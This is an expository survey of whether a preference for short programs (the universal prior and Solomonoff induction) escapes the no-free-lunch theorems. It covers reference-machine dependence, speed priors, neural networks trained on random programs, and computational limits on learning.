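The universal prior is far from uniform. It gives a 20-bit program about a thousand times the weight of a 30-bit one, so the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to problems drawn from it. Some researchers have concluded that a preference for short programs is the only inductive bias a learner needs in any field. To support this, they have to prove that some learners do better on average than others under this prior, and give someone who knows nothing about a field a reason to adopt it. Most of the dispute is about the second requirement.

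### How a limit on program length breaks the tie

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions…*, uses Wolpert and Macready's version of the theorem, which is about search algorithms. A search algorithm tries the points of a finite set one at a time and sees a score for each. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley had proved that if all the functions in a set are equally likely, all such algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function that assigns the same scores to the points in a different order. For example, if one function gives three points the scores (0, 0, 1), the set must also contain the functions that give them (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0).

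A limit on program length almost always breaks this condition. For example, suppose each of the 65,536 strings of 16 bits gets a score of 0 or 1. A very short program can score even numbers 0 and odd numbers 1, and there are about 2^65,528 ways to rearrange those scores. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so if k is 65,526 or less, some rearrangements have no program within the limit, and the set is not closed under rearrangement. A plain list of the scores takes 65,536 bits, so even a limit ten bits below the length of the list breaks the condition. For strings of 32 bytes and scores of one byte, a limit as high as 9 × 10^77 bits still breaks it.

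Streeter proved that algorithms do not all tie under the universal prior. They tie under a non-uniform distribution only if every rearrangement of a function is as probable as the function itself. If the odd-even function has a 100-bit program, its probability is at least 2^(−100). Because probabilities add up to at most 1, at most 2^100 functions can be that probable. The function has far more rearrangements than that, so some of them must be less probable than the function itself.

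He also showed that the tie holds only if one believes that the scores seen so far never make one untried point more promising than another. Suppose 1,000 points from one region have an average score of 0.7 and 1,000 from another region average 0.3. A person who accepts the tie has to regard the difference as a coincidence and expect the same score from the next point in either region. Few people who work on real search problems would accept that.

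Streeter showed only that some algorithms differ on some measure of performance, and the measure in his proof gives 1 to a single sequence of scores and 0 to all others. He admits he did not show that any algorithm beats random search. The result also doesn't favor short programs. If the set of functions with programs of at most k bits is not closed under permutation, then neither is the set of remaining functions, which have only longer programs. A preference for long programs would therefore also make some algorithms differ in performance.

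### A classifier that looks for the simplest labeling

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued for a "universal bias" with which one algorithm could succeed on all interesting problems. They first considered a learner that has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of cases. If the universal prior (rescaled to add up to 1) generates the labels and there are enough cases, some learner has an expected error below one half in predicting the unseen labels.

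The proof needs only one pattern: if every label so far is 1, the learner predicts 1 for the remaining cases. As the number of cases grows, the all-1s labeling keeps at least a fixed share of the prior, while the share of labelings that break the pattern only in the last few cases shrinks to zero. The learner therefore gains something on this pattern and need not lose anything on the others. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because the gain may be tiny.

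Their main result is about an algorithm that picks the simplest labeling of all the cases, seen and unseen, that agrees with the known labels. The complexity of a labeling is minus the logarithm of its probability under the universal prior, which is close to the length of the shortest program that prints the labels given the list of cases.

How well the algorithm does depends on which labels it gets to see. In their example, the cases are the 16 strings of four bits and the true label is the first bit. If the algorithm sees the labels of the first eight strings in numerical order, they are all 0. The simplest labeling is then probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which labels it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. (With only 16 cases, the reference machine can matter a lot, so they offer this as an illustration rather than a calculation.)

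For randomly chosen training cases, they proved a limit on the error. When the training cases are a small share of a long and easily described list, the limit is approximately

error on unseen cases ≤ 2K / m,

where K is the complexity of the true labeling in bits and m is the number of training cases. This is the off-training-set error that Wolpert insisted on.

The proof uses the algorithm's mistakes to compress a list of the training cases. Suppose there are a million cases and each becomes a training case with probability 1/10. The list of chosen cases is random, so nobody can compress it much. But the algorithm's labeling agrees with the true one on every training case, so any case where the two differ was not chosen. Someone who had both labelings could therefore use each mistake to shorten the list by at least log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits.

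If the true labeling has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the algorithm's choice is no more complex, and describing both takes at most 2,000 bits. Assume the helper programs in the proof take another 1,000. The mistakes cannot shorten the description of the list by more than these 3,000 bits, because the list is incompressible. The algorithm therefore makes at most about 20,000 mistakes on the 900,000 unseen cases, or 2.2 percent.

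None of this conflicts with Wolpert's theorem. Nearly all labelings of a million cases have a complexity of about a million bits, and for them the limit is above 100 percent. Lattimore and Hutter consider such labelings no more interesting than coin tosses. Their view is reasonable, but it is an assumption about which problems people will face.

The theorem also requires a finite set of cases, a learner that has the whole list in advance, and one fixed label for each case. Like the forecasts of Solomonoff induction, the algorithm is computable only in the limit. A computer's choice of the simplest labeling eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has.

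The Occam bound for data without noise works with any code fixed in advance, not only with programs. For a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 random examples, it limits the error to 0.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. Programs add breadth, because any labeling that is short in some code a computer can decode also has a program that is longer by at most a constant. On this basis, Lattimore and Hutter write that their bias favors no class of structured problems over another, but whether that is true depends on the size of the constants.

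### The choice of reference machine

In Ebtekar and colleagues' example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, both f(x) = x and the cubic f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit the three observations, and each belongs to a class of only 361 functions. A preference for low-degree polynomials would select f(x) = x, but it is a poor rule in general. For example, Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that is 0 for inputs from 0 to 9 and 10 for inputs from 10 to 18. This function has a very short program, but any polynomial that matches it has a degree of at least 10, because the polynomial must be 0 at ten different inputs.

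Program length handles this function well, and in ordinary programming languages f(x) = x also has a shorter program than the cubic. But Goodman's problem of green and grue arises here too. Suppose a language has a built-in command G for the cubic. The shortest program for the cubic is then G, while f(x) = x has to be written as G(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), unless the language also has a command for it.

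Rathmanner and Hutter hold that Turing machines provide a "universal and essentially objective measure of simplicity", although they note that infinitely many universal machines exist. Their argument depends on the invariance theorem, but the constant in that theorem can be larger than any data set.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed reference machines that show how badly this can turn out. One of them reads m extra bits at the start of every program and uses them to scramble what follows. Applied to prediction, such a machine runs the rest of the program as usual but flips each of the first m output bits for which the corresponding extra bit is 1. If coin tosses supply the program, the first m output bits are equally random. The machine is still universal, because a program can begin with m 0s and leave the output unchanged.

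With m equal to a million, Solomonoff induction on this machine gives 0 and 1 equal chances for each of the first million symbols, even if all of them are 0. It learns nothing from them and starts learning only afterward. Over those symbols, this universal prior is the uniform distribution of the no-free-lunch theorems. The prior satisfies the invariance theorem, with a constant of about a million bits.

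The paper is mainly about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For agents, a bad prior can do permanent harm. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter define a universal prior that gives a weight of 1/2 to a world that looks normal except that any departure from this behavior brings zero reward forever. The prior gives an ordinary universal mixture a weight of 1/200.

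As long as the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward for disobeying is less than 0.01. If the expected reward for doing nothing is higher than that, the agent will keep doing nothing. A predictor is in a better position because it sees the next symbol whatever it forecast. Leike and Hutter stress that changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors for a predictor.

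They call the scrambling machine unnatural, and most people would agree. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and in 2015 they saw no prospect of one.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection about the reference machine by pointing out that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. If a source has computable probabilities, the forecasts approach those probabilities whichever machine is used. Defenders usually answer the objection that the method is uncomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that they cannot give both answers, because the convergence result applies to the ideal method and not to its approximations.

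Two learners can both count as approximations to Solomonoff induction on some reference machine and still make different forecasts from the same data. Suppose one stops so early that it has run only programs for a fair coin, while the other has run programs for coins of every bias. After a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the first still forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads, and the second forecasts 70 percent. More tosses won't bring their forecasts together unless the first learner also gets more computing time.

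Neth seems to be right that the two standard answers do not combine. A defender could rule out the bad approximation as unreasonable, but would then have to argue about which programs a forecaster ought to run first, and the appeal to convergence was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary. A defender could instead keep the convergence result for the ideal method only, but this leaves statisticians without an answer about the methods they use.

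### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg raises an objection that applies even to the ideal method, Solomonoff induction. The proofs that the method is reliable use only the fact that its prior gives every computable source some positive weight. If someone swapped the weights of a 10-bit program and a million-bit program, the method would still converge on every computable source, although it would take longer on some of them. The theory therefore explains good prediction by the inclusion of every computable source, and Sterkenburg does not see what Occam's razor adds to that explanation.

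He supports this by pointing out that a biased coin can supply the random input and still produce the same family of priors. If the coin gives 0 with probability 0.9, a program of twenty 0s has a weight of about 0.12, far more than the 0.00001 of a shorter program of five 1s. Switching to another machine can always restore the connection between weight and length, but that only shows that "short" means "probable under the chosen prior".

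The argument shows that the convergence theorems don't support simplicity, but it doesn't show that the order of the weights is unimportant. For any finite amount of data, the regret depends on the weights, and two learners that both include every hypothesis can differ in regret by a million bits. A preference for short programs would affect this regret, but the theorems give no reason to prefer any particular order. Sterkenburg concludes that advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it.

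### Program length relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They agree that every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language, and that "simplicity" can therefore describe any preference. In their 2026 paper, they replace simplicity with accessibility, the idea they adapted from Schurz. Under accessibility, the length of a program depends on the information a learner already has.

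Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with *Hamlet*. Sending the play to a stranger takes the whole text, or a compressed file if the stranger can unpack it. One line with the right address is enough for someone with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. The length of the message depends on what the recipient already has. They call everything a learner has its "information vantage point".

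They represent it as an endless tape of bits that programs can read. For an AI program with access to a computer, the tape might contain its disks and a copy of the World Wide Web, so a short program could fetch a programming language, some data and a trained model. Their main theorem uses the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | A fixed universal computer with a program tape and a data tape |
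| q | The contents of the learner's data tape |
| x | The sequence of bits to predict |
| M^q(x) | The probability that the output of U begins with x, with q on the data tape and coin tosses on the program tape |
| p | The code of a rival predictor, including any data in it |
| μ_p(x) | The probability that the output of U begins with x, with p on the program tape and coin tosses on the data tape |
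| L(M^q, x) and L(μ_p, x) | The total log losses of the learner and the rival on x |
| MI^q(p : x) | The number of bits by which the learner's loss on x would fall if its data tape contained p as well as q |
| MI^p(q : x) | The number of bits by which the loss of a learner with only p would fall if it also had q |

MI stands for mutual information. The theorem is that, for every q, p and x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) ≤ MI^q(p : x).

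Both inequalities hold up to an additive constant that depends only on U. The left side is the learner's regret, so a rival can beat the learner by a large margin only if the rival's code contains information about x that the learner did not have.

Suppose the learner's loss on some data is 600,000 bits. The loss would be 590,000 bits if the tape held the rival's code instead of the learner's own information, and 550,000 if it held both. The rival's code then has 50,000 bits of information about the data that the learner lacks, and the learner has 40,000 that the rival lacks. The regret is at most the difference, 10,000 bits, plus the constant.

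The proof is short. A learner with p on its data tape can run the rival's code, so its loss is at most a constant above the rival's. The remaining step compares a learner with q to a learner with p. If each also received the other's tape, their losses would be equal up to a constant. The difference between their original losses is therefore, up to a constant, the difference in how much the other's tape would reduce each loss.

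This improves on the older regret bound, which counts the whole length of the rival's program. If that program includes infinitely many random bits, for instance because the rival's training method uses them, the older bound is infinite and therefore useless. The new bound is still small because random bits contain almost no information about the data.

A second theorem limits how much anyone can gain by designing a better rival. Suppose a person with the same information q writes the code p by some procedure, perhaps using random choices. If the program for this procedure is r bits long, p contains on average at most r bits of information about x beyond q, again up to a constant. A rival whose code contains the next 1,000 tosses of a fair coin would have an advantage of 1,000 bits, but a person guessing the tosses would write that code only once in 2^1,000 attempts.

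### A justification, or prior knowledge in a new place?

The best case for calling this a justification is that it assumes nothing about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues contrast their theorem with a companion result: if a computable source generates the data, the learner's average regret against every possible rival is at most the complexity of that source, given q. They think the companion result is weak because nothing the learner has guarantees that the source is simple. But what the learner has does limit which rivals anyone could build from it. If every physical process is computable, as they suppose, then an engineer who designs a predictor is also following a computable procedure, and the second theorem applies to her.

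On this view, a learner favors accessible hypotheses because they are the only ones that it, or anyone in its position, could have acted on, so it doesn't need to believe that the world is simple.

A program could settle on f(x) = x after seeing only that f(4) = 4. Nobody would have settled on the cubic at that stage, because its formula contains 4, 8 and 11, and 8 and 11 had not yet come up. There are 969 ways to choose three inputs out of 19, so having this cubic ready in advance, rather than another like it, would take about ten bits of information about which inputs would come up. This reasoning explains, without assuming any preference for low-degree polynomials, why the cubic looks tailored to the data.

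The best argument for the opposite view comes from an appendix to the same paper. Ebtekar and colleagues concede there that if q is finite, apart from an endless run of 0s, one can build its contents into another universal computer. Their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction with that computer as the reference machine, so choosing a vantage point is the same as choosing a machine.

After the three observations, a learner whose tape already contains the command G predicts that f(0) is 9, while a learner with an ordinary tape predicts 0. The theorem applies equally to both. It guarantees that no rival accessible from a learner's own tape would do much better than that learner, but it gives no reason to prefer one tape to the other. The possible loss is not always negligible. The 16 unseen values of the function contain at most 68 bits, so a learner that needs 30 extra bits to reach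 the right function may lose almost half of the possible gain.

The authors reply that learners do not choose their vantage points. People have the languages, data and habits that history gave them, and if they know of a more suitable computer, they can put a description of it on the tape. A learner that knows three computers can list all of them and use only a few bits to point to the best. This removes one kind of arbitrariness, since nobody has to pick a language in advance, but it describes a learner that already knows a great deal. The constants also still depend on U, and the authors suggest that people agree on a computer that is easy to build from the laws of physics.

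They apply the same idea to the origin of life, where there was no earlier learner to supply the information. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions with small circuits would have been common among the first organisms, and natural selection could build on them. If this is right, it explains how learning could begin without a designer. But the explanation depends on chemistry, and a world with different chemistry could have started with a different bias. Explaining where the bias came from also doesn't give us a reason to expect it to succeed in the future.

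Another result in the paper suggests that information on the tape does not even replace the assumption that the future resembles the past. Suppose a learner has seen a long run of 0s. If the run is the beginning of the sequence it is predicting, the probability it gives to a 1 falls toward zero as the run gets longer. If the run is on the data tape and the learner is starting a new sequence, that probability never falls below some fixed positive number, however long the run is. The evidence is the same in both cases, but in the second the learner has to allow for the new sequence being unrelated to the old one.

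The theorem therefore seems to move the prior knowledge rather than justify it. Ebtekar and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that they cannot be sure their method will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative is substantially better. Their claim addresses whether a different method would have made better use of the same information, but not Hume's question of why that information should bear on the next case at all.

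The narrower answer holds for log loss, under which a learner can hedge, but fails when the learner has to name the next symbol. Putnam's construction then yields a sequence on which the learner is wrong every time. Over a million symbols, at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would make at most 500,000 mistakes, though neither uses any information about the sequence. The paper describes such a sequence as unlikely to arise naturally, since constructing it takes an uncomputable procedure, and leaves a bound for other losses to future work.

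The learner in the theorem is also uncomputable. The theorem guarantees that no accessible rival can do much better, but no program of any length can carry out this learner's method, so by the paper's own standard it is not accessible to anyone.

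## 2002 to 2026: building computable approximations

A learner that a computer can run cannot wait indefinitely for programs that may never finish. One solution is to penalize each program for its running time as well as its length. Levin designed a search on this principle in 1973. In phase i, the computer runs every program of length L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, so a program that is one bit shorter gets twice as much time. A program of L bits that needs t steps therefore finishes in the first phase whose number is at least L + log₂ t. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30. By the end of that phase, the computer has taken about 62 billion steps, or 60 million times as many as the program needs. Levin search suits problems such as factoring, where a computer can easily check an answer, but each extra bit in the program slightly more than doubles the search time.

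### Priors that penalize slow programs

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned Levin's search into a prior called the speed prior. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike proposed a variant and proved the first general results about how well such priors predict. The table gives the weight of a program of L bits that takes t steps to print the data. The weights for Schmidhuber's prior are accurate to within a constant factor.

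| Prior | Weight | Weight of a 10-bit program that takes 2^20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(−L) | 2^(−10) |
| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | 2^(−L) / t | 2^(−30) |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−2L) / t | 2^(−40) |

Both speed priors are computable. In Schmidhuber's version, the phases of the search after phase k add at most 2^(−k) to the total, so a computer can stop at any phase with a known limit on the error. No program can compute such a limit for the universal prior.

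The variant loses little accuracy if a fast program produces the data. Suppose a 50-bit program prints n symbols in n² steps. Its weight in the variant is 2^(−50)/n², so the total log loss is at most 50 + 2 log₂ n bits. For a million symbols, this bound is 90 bits, compared with 50 for Solomonoff induction and 140 for Schmidhuber's prior, which counts the program's length twice. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so these bounds also limit the number of mistakes.

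But if the program takes 2^n steps to print n symbols, the limit for the variant becomes 50 + n bits, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. The speed priors therefore have useful guarantees only for patterns a computer can produce reasonably quickly.

Random sources are harder for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that prints n coin tosses needs about n bits, and counting those bits twice gives the tosses a weight of roughly 2^(−2n), so the proof allows an extra loss of one bit per toss. For Filan and colleagues' own variant, the expected extra log loss grows only with the logarithm of n if a computer can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n). They suspect that this result does not extend to Schmidhuber's prior, but they left the question open.

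The variant takes much longer to compute. Their method for calculating Schmidhuber's prior on n symbols takes time that grows roughly as 4^n in the worst case, or about 10^60 steps for 100 symbols. The variant takes doubly exponential time, because after k phases they can only show that the part not yet calculated is at most 2/(k + 1). For sequences that a program prints in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time to calculate, while the variant takes exponential time.

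An argument like Putnam's shows that no method can bring the worst case down to polynomial time. If a computer could calculate the variant in polynomial time, it could also produce, in polynomial time, the sequence that always contradicts the variant's forecasts. The variant would then be wrong about every symbol, although it is guaranteed to make only a logarithmic number of mistakes on such a sequence. To learn every polynomial-time pattern, a learner must therefore take more than polynomial time.

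The statistician Vladimir Vovk had made the opposite trade-off in 1989. His method runs in polynomial time, but the user must first set a polynomial limit on the running time of the sources it can learn, and the method has no guarantee for slower sources.

### Networks trained on random programs

The universal prior is impossible to calculate, but it is easy to draw samples from it by feeding random bits to a universal machine. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on such samples. In the toy machine with three rules, 17 out of 18 outputs that begin with 0000 continue with another 0. A network that minimizes its average log loss on many outputs will therefore learn to forecast a 0 with probability 17/18, matching the exact calculation. Training takes a long time, but the trained network makes each forecast quickly and without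 running any programs.

The samples cannot be perfect, because some programs never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols and gave it 200 memory cells. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions, in which every string of instructions is valid. The random input need not come from a fair coin, so they also sampled from a better-chosen distribution over programs, which produced 137 times as many programs with interesting output.

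"Learning Universal Predictors" compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These included transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Each network trained on 64 million sequences from one of three sources.

- Some sequences came from random trees of the kind that context-tree weighting handles. Here the best possible forecasts are known, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched them almost exactly.
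- Others came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or doing arithmetic. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.
- The rest came from the random programs. All the networks had a lower loss than a benchmark based on the length of a tidied-up version of the program behind each sequence, although they never saw the program.

That benchmark is loose. Many other programs may print the same symbols, so the ideal loss could be much lower, and nobody can calculate it. The experiment with trees is better evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, but it covers a narrow class of sources.

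Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on random programs could do the other tasks. The transformers became somewhat more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs improved most on the trees. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. This failure is serious because a universal predictor has to keep improving as a sequence gets longer. Even without it, a trained network would be a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction would give a sequence that the network never learns.

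A network can also learn to carry out computations from random programs. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to execute meaningless random programs step by step. It then correctly ran human-written programs, including ones for binary multiplication and logic puzzles. Its task was easier in one respect, because it received the program and did not have to infer it from the output.

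### Letting a second network write the programs

Most random programs print nothing worth learning. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed distribution with a second network, the generator, which learns what to write while the first network, the learner, trains on the generator's output. Both start from random parameters, and neither trains on natural data.

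Rewarding the generator for useful programs is difficult. If the reward is for output that the learner predicts badly, the generator can earn it by adding random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead compared the direction in which a program's output would push the learner's parameters with the direction in which those parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is high when the push is strong and lies along the same line as that movement. Output that the learner has already mastered produces almost no push, and noise should push in unrelated directions. The researchers chose this rule after trying several others at small scale.

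By round 512, the generator had written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers, powers of three, and quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared in 164 million programs drawn from the fixed distribution, so the expected wait with that distribution was more than 53,000 rounds.

They tested the learners on natural data, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies and human DNA. The loss fell steadily with the amount of computation, approximately as

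loss = E + A × C^(−b),

where C is the computation used, E is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and A and b are constants fitted to each type of data. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25 percent of the remaining gap to the floor. In earlier studies that trained directly on text, the figure was between 10 and 20 percent. This comparison says nothing about the floors themselves, which should be higher without natural data. Cowsik and colleagues point out that no amount of this training can teach a network facts about a particular world.

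Networks trained on the fixed distribution improved much more slowly. Both methods could draw on the same programs, so the difference came from the weights they gave those programs. Solomonoff's convergence theorems require only that every source have a positive weight, but with limited computation, it mattered a great deal which programs came first.

Networks trained on random sentences from artificial grammars, which gave them a narrower bias, did better than the self-play networks on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. Self-play also prepared networks well for ordinary training. On a collection of sound recordings, a network that started from self-play reached its final loss after 320 million bytes of data, while one that started from random parameters took 496 million to reach its own. The two final losses were close, and the comparison does not count the computation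 spent on self-play.

All these networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, very small by current standards. Cowsik and colleagues also used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about natural data entered the process.

### Close on average, far off on rare sources

Training makes a network's average loss small but never exactly minimal. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) asked how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for such a network. They assumed that, on sequences drawn from the universal mixture, the network's expected total log loss is at most η bits above the mixture's own.

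Averaged over sources according to their weights in the mixture, the network does almost as well as the ideal. Its total squared error is at most 0.69 × η higher. For a single source of weight w, however, they could only show that

total squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For a source of complexity K, the weight is about 2^(−K), so the second term is about η × 2^K and doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

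They also proved that this term is unavoidable. For example, a source might always begin with a string to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A predictor could copy the mixture everywhere else but give both symbols equal chances for the 10,000 steps after this string. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit of loss, and only in about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture, so η is less than 0.01. But the source always produces the string, so the predictor guesses blindly 10,000 times. If the string's probability were 2^(−40), the predictor could make 10 billion blind guesses with the same η. Li and Teng found infinitely many sources for which the penalty is of this order under the universal mixture.

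Their example is a predictor built to fail, so it shows only that a low average loss cannot rule out this kind of failure, not that trained networks fail in this way. Someone who cares about a rare family of sources can add examples of it to the training data. If the family makes up a tenth of the new mixture, the penalty for the family as a whole is of the order of 10 × η, however rare it was before.

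The choice of reference machine also matters more for a learned approximation than for an exact universal prior. Between two exact priors, a difference of c bits in program length changes the total log loss by a constant of about c bits. If a network has learned to approximate one machine's prior and is tested on sources weighted by the other's, the bound on its average error contains the term 4^c × η. With c = 10, this multiplies η by about a million.

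Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extended the theorem to agents, which use their forecasts to choose actions and so determine what they see next. A planner tends to choose actions whose results its model overrates, and the training data may seldom have covered those actions. If the agent reaches some situation κ times as often as the training data did, the extra error can be on the order of κ × η × 2^K. The factors κ and 2^K multiply only when the agent's observations have revealed which source it faces before it makes the forecasts. Suwandi also showed that computable predictors can incur the full penalty, so the problem does not come from the uncomputability of the ideal predictor.

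### Compressing a single problem

A learner can also compress just the problem it has to solve, without training data from other problems. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu tried this in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). Each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning tests, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, Liao and Gu started a new network with 76,000 parameters set at random. They adjusted it to minimize an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe that puzzle, and read off the missing grid from the result. The method solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

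This shows that description length alone can guide a learner to a rule from two or three examples. The network still had prior knowledge, however, because Liao and Gu designed it to treat all colors alike and all directions alike, which suits these puzzles. Models with extensive pretraining now do far better. The makers of the puzzles released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

For a large network, it is much less obvious how to measure description length. Counting every parameter at full precision makes networks look far more complex than the rules they have learned, and any cheaper code for the parameters has a bias of its own. Peter Shaw and three coauthors proved in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that transformers have codes with a guarantee like that of Kolmogorov complexity. Up to a constant that does not depend on the data, the best total code length is at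 most the minimum of

K(f) + (log loss of f on the labels),

over all functions f that a program can compute within given limits on time and memory, where K(f) is the length of the shortest such program. As the limits rise, the bound approaches the best that any two-part code can achieve.

The proof builds a transformer that imitates a universal machine. More layers give the machine more time, and a longer input gives it more memory. A few adjustable entries placed before the input store the program, and the rest of the network interprets it. A prior assigns a weight of 2^(−L) to the parameters that encode an L-bit program.

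This prior is impractical for training a network because it excludes everything except imitations of the machine. Shaw and his coauthors therefore constructed a smoother prior that has the same guarantee and that standard training methods can optimize. They tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had built a solution by hand. That solution had a short description under their measure and worked well on new cases. But standard training methods did not find any such solution when they started from random parameters.

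The guarantee applies only to the minimum, so it does not help a learner that cannot find it. The constant may also be large compared with the data. The experiment suggests that, at least for this task, a good measure of simplicity is easier to write down than to minimize.

### What a learner with limited time can find

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how hard it is to find the shortest program. A cipher can stretch a 256-bit key into a million bits that no known fast method can tell apart from coin tosses. A short program containing the cipher and the key can generate these bits, but they look like noise to a learner that cannot find the key. Conversely, a short program is enough to train AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, but the resulting network is far larger than the program because it stores what the program computed during training.

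Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced a measure for such cases in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). They use a two-part code whose hypotheses are programs that run within a time limit. The code selects the program with the smallest sum of its own length and its expected log loss on the data. That program's length is the epiplexity of the data, or the structure that a learner with that much time can extract, and its expected log loss is the remaining randomness. The cipher's output has almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of randomness. A long run of 0s has very little of either.

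In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity from a training run. Cowsik and colleagues added up the loss above its final level. They found more epiplexity in the output of later generators, and networks trained on that output also predicted natural text, sound and images better. The estimate depends on the network and its computing budget, as it should under this definition, so it is not an absolute measure of structure that could settle which prior to use.

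The cipher also shows why a fast learner is unlikely to be universal. If a learner could quickly learn every pattern that a fast program with a secret key can produce, it could distinguish the cipher's output from coin tosses, and the cipher would not be secure. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results in this area. Under standard conjectures in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a moderate-size circuit can compute, or every distribution that a computer can sample quickly.

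These results are compatible with the speed priors' guarantees. Schmidhuber's prior can predict easy sequences in polynomial time, but that time includes a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length of the program that generates the sequence. For a program that contains a 128-bit key, this factor is at least 2^256, or about 10^77. The time still counts as polynomial because the factor does not grow with the amount of data.

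Much of the survey concerns the compression problem of deciding whether a given string can be printed within a given time by a program within a given length. Researchers do not know whether a fast method can solve it. In many settings, a fast test that separates structured strings from random ones is enough to build a fast learner, even though the test only answers yes or no and a learner needs the program itself or at least its predictions. Finding out whether data can be compressed may therefore be almost as hard as learning from them.

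The impossibility results concern learning everything in a very broad class. Goldberg and colleagues note that narrower tasks are more likely to have efficient methods. Nothing in cryptography implies that speech or photographs resemble the output of a cipher. A fast learner can do well on such data if its bias suits the data, but its success then depends on that bias, not on universality.

### The objection to a "gold standard"

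Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for learning systems. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, in which philosophers describe norms of reasoning that no real person can satisfy but that people can try to approach. He objects that every computable method counts as an approximation, because one can design a universal machine on which the only programs within a given limit on length and running time are those that carry out that method. The machine is still universal because longer programs can do everything else. Even a forecaster that always answers "50 percent" approximates some universal predictor in this sense.

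He argues that the claim that machine learning is approaching Solomonoff induction is empty as a description, because it would have been true whatever methods people had invented. The ideal also does not help researchers choose a machine or predict which of two approximations will do better with the data at hand. He thinks they would do better to study the bias their methods actually have.

Defenders can reply that the machine and the limits can be chosen in advance. Grau-Moya and colleagues fixed a small programming language, a number of steps and an output length before training. The distance between a network and that prior is then well defined, and Li and Teng's theorems show what follows if it is small. This answers the charge of emptiness, but it turns the ideal into one specific prior, and someone still has to show that this prior suits the data. Cowsik and colleagues' networks made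 slow progress on a fixed distribution over programs, which is evidence that universality alone does not make a prior suitable.

The speed priors support another answer. As Sterkenburg says, no computable method has a guarantee that covers all computable sources, but some have one for a smaller class, such as all sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. On this view, a good approximation is one whose guarantee covers many sources for the computing time it uses. This rules out a forecaster that always answers "50 percent", which has no such guarantee. Like the guarantees of minimum description length, these are relative to a class of sources. So far, the methods with the broadest guarantees have been far too slow to use.

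Ebtekar and colleagues defend the ideal as an explanation of learning rather than a method for it. They regard their preference for accessible programs as the only known answer to the "meta" no-free-lunch theorem, and they see preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate a learner with this preference. That evidence would escape Sterkenburg's objection only if it concerned an information vantage point described in advance and came from a test that a system could fail.

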